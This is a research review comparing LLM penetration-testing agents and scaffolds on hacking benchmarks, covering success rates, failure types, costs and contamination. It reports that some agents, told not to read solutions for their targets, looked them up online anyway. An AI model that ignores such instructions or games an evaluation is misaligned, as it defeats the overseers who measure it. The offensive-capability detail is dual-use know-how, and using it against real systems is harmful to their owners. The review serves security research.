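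Cheaper attacks already seem to matter. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence while reducing their costs. It attributed this largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with either cheap, capable open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

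According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. This fits the idea that agents can add to the threat by making ordinary attacks cheaper, even if they don't invent better ones. But the NCSC's account gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed for each success.

The situation has also changed quickly. In his September article, Martin wrote that no one had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software patches. Two months later, he reported the NCSC's "marked rise". The two statements use different standards, so they don't show how large the increase was.

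Success rates can go out of date just as fast. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the range that the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved. An organisation that based its risk assessment on the older model's result would have seriously underestimated the newer ones. But AISI tested the models with safeguards off, so the results don't measure what a criminal could do with the public versions.

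On the day AISI published these results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the IT company fromIT, summarises the agency's view that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The NCSC's protective advice is not new, but the agency wants organisations to act on it faster.

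## Which failures shrink with better models and scaffolds

Researchers disagree about whether planning failures will shrink as models improve. Deng and colleagues separate limits that fade with better models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools, from difficulties that come from the task itself. In a long attack, feedback is often ambiguous, and the agent has to decide how much effort to spend on each path without knowing how hard it is. Deng and colleagues expect planning failures to persist in better models unless the scaffold helps with that decision. Lovelace and colleagues also see planning as the likely bottleneck, but they expect agents to improve as models get better at planning.

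Researchers can test these views by changing only the model or only the scaffold, but many comparisons change both. For example, in Lovelace and colleagues' tests, the original PentestGPT stalled about halfway through two practice machines, while the autonomous version completed every subtask on both. The model, the scaffold and the human operator's role all differed between the two versions, so any of them could have produced the improvement.

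### Newer models in the same scaffold

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran the clearest test of models alone in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They ran Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, on all 104 XBOW web puzzles without adding security features. Each model attempted the full set twice.

| Model | Average solved per pass | Solved at least once | Solved in both passes | Solved in only one |
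|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | 59 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | 74 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | 93 | 6 |

The share of failed attempts fell from 33% with GPT-5 to 8% with GPT-5.5. The agent also became more consistent. Of the puzzles it solved at least once, it solved 27% in only one of the two passes with GPT-5, compared with 6% with GPT-5.5. Some of that drop follows from the higher solve rate, because a model that solves nearly everything has little room to vary.

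The newer models also had higher spending limits, up to $5 per puzzle instead of $0.75. But GPT-5.5 solved 89 puzzles for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes combined, so the larger budget explains only part of the gain.

Failures became rarer but more expensive. A failed attempt cost 3.4 times as much as a successful one with GPT-5 and eight times as much with GPT-5.5. The higher limit allowed this increase, but the increase also means that GPT-5.5 kept spending on puzzles it couldn't solve.

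*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump one model generation earlier. Its simplest agent solved 9 of 30 XBOW puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. A puzzle counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

Both studies used short tasks and a single scaffold for each comparison. The audit by Yu and colleagues shows that the same model change can help one system and not another. Switching to GPT-5.1 doubled PentestAgent's Pass@3 but left EnIGMA's unchanged. Across all three systems, valid successes rose from 23 to 46 in 180 runs.

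The labels from the audit also show which failures became less common. This table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs and combines the three systems:

| Failure | Runs with GPT-4.1 (of 180) | Runs with GPT-5.1 (of 180) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability attached to the wrong component | 72 | 52 | −28% |
| Repeated mistakes within the run | 110 | 84 | −24% |
| Wrong assumptions about software | 93 | 71 | −24% |
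| Wrong success criterion | 82 | 63 | −23% |
| Path drift | 89 | 74 | −17% |
| No working procedure | 126 | 109 | −13% |
| Tool misuse | 61 | 55 | −10% |
| Nearly finished, but no evidence | 11 | 12 | +9% |
| All failed runs | 157 | 134 | −15% |

Tool misuse fell the least of the common failures, while repeated mistakes, which look more like a planning problem, fell by nearly a quarter. This fits poorly with the idea that better models fix execution failures but not planning failures. If they mainly fixed gaps in knowledge and tool use, tool misuse should have fallen the most.

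The combined figures obscure large differences between scaffolds. Repeated mistakes became rarer in PentestAgent but more common in PentestGPT. Yu and colleagues also labelled only failed runs, so part of each decline is due to the 23 additional successes. A newer model seems able to reduce either kind of failure, but how much depends on the scaffold.

### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested a much wider range of models in one scaffold. They built 300 servers from 30 publicly known vulnerabilities. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three up-to-date services with no known weaknesses. The agent received the server's address, two scanning tools and the Metasploit exploit library, but no web search. A server counted as solved if the agent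 took control of it in at least one of three runs, each limited to about 40 minutes or 40 steps.

Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 came within two percentage points of it on the simpler servers. Success rates correlated with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, at 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. Distractions had surprisingly little effect, as the average success rate was about 39% with one harmless service and about 36% with three.

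Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools and 42% to models using the tools badly. The other 12% or so include cases where agents attacked harmless services until they ran out of steps, kept scanning when they already had enough information, or overfilled the context window.

Some tool failures were simple. In one case, the model scanned only the most common ports, found a harmless service and assumed it had found every service, so it missed the vulnerable one on another port. When the same kind of scan found nothing, models often widened it, so they corrected empty results more easily than plausible but incomplete ones.

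Other failures came mostly from the tools rather than the model. Metasploit had no exploit for some of the vulnerabilities, and the scanners couldn't always identify the software on the target. A stronger model with the same tools might therefore do little better on those servers, and 69.3% is a poor guide to what Gemini 3 Pro could have done with a better scaffold.

These results are consistent with the finding that planning failures dominate long attacks. Deng and colleagues also found mostly capability gaps on short tasks, and taking over one server through a known vulnerability is a fairly short task. The studies' failure labels also overlap. After choosing the wrong exploit, models often kept changing its settings instead of trying another. Luo and colleagues count this as bad tool use, but Yu and colleagues would probably have labelled it a repeated mistake as well.

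### Whether scaffolds matter less with newer models

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its advantage should shrink when the model improves. Deng and colleagues report this pattern on XBOW. With GPT-4o, the five systems they compared completed 27% to 39% of the puzzles, so the best system completed 44% more puzzles than the worst. With GPT-5, the range was 40% to 49%, and the best completed 22.5% more than the worst.

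The gap shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points. Much of the relative decline comes from the weakest systems' higher scores, which make the same gap look smaller.

The practice machines give even weaker support. Deng and colleagues say that the gap narrowed from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a system specialised for Windows networks. With Cochise included, the gap widened from two machines to four, because Cochise broke into four of the 13 machines with either model while VulnBot went from six to eight. In later tests with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the four older general-purpose systems scored between 50% and 61% on XBOW, an 11-point gap. Newer models clearly raised the scores of nearly every system, but they didn't reliably bring the systems closer together.

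Dhakal and colleagues compared specialised systems with Codex, a plain coding agent, running on a similar model. MAPTA, which divides the work between three agents, had a published score of 76.9% on XBOW with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex. PentestGPT v2 had a published score of 85% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 points above Codex, but that was the best of three trials. Its average was 83%, about three points above Codex's average.

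These differences are only approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either specialised system and had to repair about 40 of the puzzles. They did test security-specific instructions directly, by giving two versions to Codex with GPT-5. Codex solved an average of 61 and 64 puzzles per pass with these instructions, compared with 70 without them. Advice on how to attack a website may add little for a model that already knows it.

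Bouchari and colleagues had more control because they built three designs themselves and ran each with GPT-5. The first was a single agent. The second added a reviewer that could reject an action before the agent took it, and the third had both the reviewer and a planner.

| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
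| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| With a reviewer | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| With a reviewer and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |

The added structure did not raise the number of puzzles solved at least once. It made success more repeatable and reduced the cost, but nearly tripled the time. The single agent's failed runs were typically the longest, because it lost focus and tried one plausible but irrelevant approach after another. The version with a planner gave up sooner, after about 40 of its 50 permitted steps on average.

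The reviewer was less useful without a plan. It judged each action without seeing the whole run, so it couldn't assess the overall approach. It rejected 18% of actions on hard puzzles, compared with 5% on easy ones, and in failed runs the two agents tended to repeat a cycle of rejection and revision.

Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5. It solved 19 puzzles, the same number as their own designs, and they describe the performance as comparable. But Claude Code had only one attempt at each puzzle, while their designs needed three attempts to reach 19 and averaged between 15 and 18 per attempt. Claude Code may therefore have been the stronger agent, but the scaffolds can't be compared fairly because they ran on different models.

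All the GPT-5 designs and Claude Code struggled with the same kinds of puzzle, including flaws in a website's business rules, flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests, and database attacks in which the website never displays the stolen data. These database attacks give the agent uncertain feedback, because it has to infer each result indirectly. Four of the nine XBOW puzzles that PentestGPT v2 failed even with Claude Opus 4.5 also involved this kind of attack.

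However, most of these barriers seem to have been temporary. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex failed both attempts on only five challenges in the whole XBOW benchmark, so it must have solved at least six of the 11 that every GPT-5 design failed. The repairs may account for some of those solves.

### Tests of added planning and memory

Deng and colleagues make the most direct claim about planning. They report that estimating difficulty during a run reduced the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability failures did not change. If both figures are shares of the original failures, 31% of the failed attempts became successes, and planning problems still caused about 39% of the remaining failures.

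The paper gives this result in its introduction without breaking it down by system or benchmark, so it is hard to assess. Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which Deng and colleagues started with a basic agent running on GPT-5.2 and added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time.

| Version | XBOW puzzles solved | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
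| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-based planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short web puzzles and made no difference on GOAD, the Windows network. Planning and memory each let the agent compromise one more machine there. This fits the division between capability gaps and planning failures, but gains of one machine on a five-machine network are limited evidence. The components were also always added in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory would help without planning.

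The basic agent was a weak baseline. With GPT-5.2, it solved 54% of the XBOW puzzles, while plain Codex averaged 79.8%. Codex also slightly outscored the version with both better tools and difficulty-based planning. On short tasks, a good general-purpose agent may already do much of what these additions are meant to do. Nobody has published the same comparison on GOAD, where the additions should matter more.

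Li and colleagues compared their own system, MazeRunner, with Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026. Each system could use up to 20 million tokens per machine.

| Model | MazeRunner | PentestGPT v2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7% of subtasks | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 36.9% | 32.9% |

With Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner gained at least ordinary user access to six machines, including full control of two. The other systems each gained user access to two machines but full control of none. With DeepSeek-V3.2, MazeRunner's lead over PentestGPT v2 shrank from 11 percentage points to less than three, and each took full control of one machine.

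Each combination of scaffold and model had only one run per machine, so luck could have made a considerable difference. MazeRunner completed 17 more subtasks than PentestGPT v2 with Sonnet 4.5, and seven of those came from one machine, Kobold. MazeRunner's score ranged from 39.6% to 48.3% across four models, a spread close to the differences between scaffolds.

Better scaffolds improved results on machines of moderate length but barely improved them on the two longest machines, which have 21 and 22 subtasks. The best system on these two, MazeRunner with GPT-5.2, completed only four subtasks on each.

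The evidence on memory is mixed. When Li and colleagues removed MazeRunner's separate store of tasks and clues, it completed 58.8% of subtasks on five machines, down from 73.5%, and its overhead rose by about 27%. They had chosen machines that the complete system had already broken into with GPT-5.2, which may have made the loss look larger. Lovelace and colleagues added notes to PentestGPT and saw no improvement, but the autonomous version had no lost findings for the notes to restore. These results are compatible because memory can help only if the agent would otherwise lose something it needs.

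Lovelace and colleagues then tried a longer target with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. In three exploratory runs on a Hack The Box machine called Enigma, the agent used all 60 of its permitted decisions each time and never gained access. It created 56 to 59 tasks per run, nearly all to gather information or test an idea. The final records contain only four tasks that attempted an exploit, all in the same run.

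The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, so it had not forgotten its earlier work. It kept investigating narrower questions about the same two services, returning to them 20 to 25 times per run. This is the clearest evidence that endless reconnaissance can persist even with a recent model and reliable storage. However, the evidence comes from only three runs in one scaffold, which lets the planner propose just one new task at a time. The same model might commit to an attack sooner in a different scaffold.

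Incalmo has the largest reported effect of any scaffold. According to Markovic, it reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated environments, while the strongest alternative succeeded in 3. But Li and colleagues point out that Incalmo relies partly on predefined scripts, so some of the gain probably comes from giving the model less to do. The gain is useful to a tester, but it doesn't show that the model became better at managing a long attack.

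### Were the earlier results contaminated?

Li and colleagues argue that some published success rates are too high because agents found the answers online. PentestGPT v2, for example, builds on Claude Code, which can search the web. Li and colleagues say its developers considered when official solutions came out but overlooked unofficial ones, some of which the agent retrieved. They call the resulting contamination severe and say it explains why PentestGPT v2 did much worse in their tests than in the original paper.

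They also report that on older benchmarks, including XBOW, models recognised the targets and quickly recalled known solutions from their training. Banning web searches wouldn't prevent this.

In their own tests, Li and colleagues told every agent not to read solutions for the target and then checked the traces. Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 sometimes looked up solutions on the web anyway, with clear evidence in at least two cases. The researchers discarded everything those agents did after reading a solution.

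It is less clear how much this inflated the original results, because the two studies also used different models and machines, and Li and colleagues limited the number of tokens. Any of these differences could have lowered PentestGPT v2's score.

Deng and colleagues published their paper about six months before the objection and answer only part of it. They excluded puzzle solutions from the system's built-in knowledge base, but that wouldn't stop an agent from finding them online. They accept that public solutions to the older machines may have inflated the absolute scores, but argue that the planning components should still help on unfamiliar targets.

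Their best evidence is a live Hack The Box competition in 2025, with 13 new machines whose official solutions were not yet available. PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, completed ten of them and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two at the top difficulty level. It could still have copied from unofficial solutions, which Li and colleagues object to.

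Contamination also complicates the comparison between models. A newer model may have seen more discussion of XBOW during training, so some of the rise from 67% to 92% could come from familiarity with the puzzles. Dhakal and colleagues gave every puzzle a new random flag so that an agent couldn't recite the answer, but an agent could still remember how the puzzle works.

In the 300-server test, Gemini 3 Pro exploited a vulnerability it couldn't have memorized, because its training data ended in January 2025 and the vulnerability became public that April. It identified the software, searched Metasploit for a matching exploit and ran it. The exploit was ready-made, so this shows that a model can use unfamiliar tools and knowledge, but not that it can invent a new attack.

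### How far the evidence lags behind current models

Models change while researchers are still studying their failures. Measuring success rates takes the least time, and studying traces in detail takes the most.

| Study | Published | Newest models tested | Evidence about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 200 coded traces, none from these models |
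| Bouchari and colleagues | May 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Runs compared with solutions worked out by hand |
| Luo and colleagues | June 2026 | Models released up to December 2025 | Main causes of failure across 19 models |
| Dhakal and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mainly scores and costs |
| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 56 coded runs, none with GPT-5.2 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Three stalled runs with this model |
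| Yu and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 291 coded traces |

GPT-5.1 was already a year old when Yu and colleagues published the most detailed audit. *APT-Agent*, from May 2026, used an even older model, GPT-4o from 2024. In 70 runs per system against seven services, its agent succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 49% for Script Kiddie and 19% for PentestGPT. The comparison is fair because all three systems ran on GPT-4o, but the 65-point gap over PentestGPT may be far smaller on a current model.

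GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. This is the strongest recent evidence that long attacks are becoming manageable. An attack of that length requires an agent to keep track of its findings, connect the stages and recover from mistakes. Deng and colleagues doubted that better models alone would provide these abilities, so at least some of the planning failures they described now look temporary.

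Success on Zero Energy doesn't show which failures have disappeared, because an agent with a large enough budget can repeat scans, drift or misjudge a result several times and still finish. None of the studies in the table has classified the failures in traces from models of that generation, so nobody can yet compare those models' mistakes with the ones in the audit.

Deng and colleagues also list two difficulties that these tests barely cover. Defenders may plant decoys, such as a fake vulnerable service, which can fool even an agent that checks its evidence. Real engagements can also last for weeks, so the tester has to connect findings from many sessions. The case for lasting limits is strongest for difficulties like these, which make feedback less certain or the task longer.
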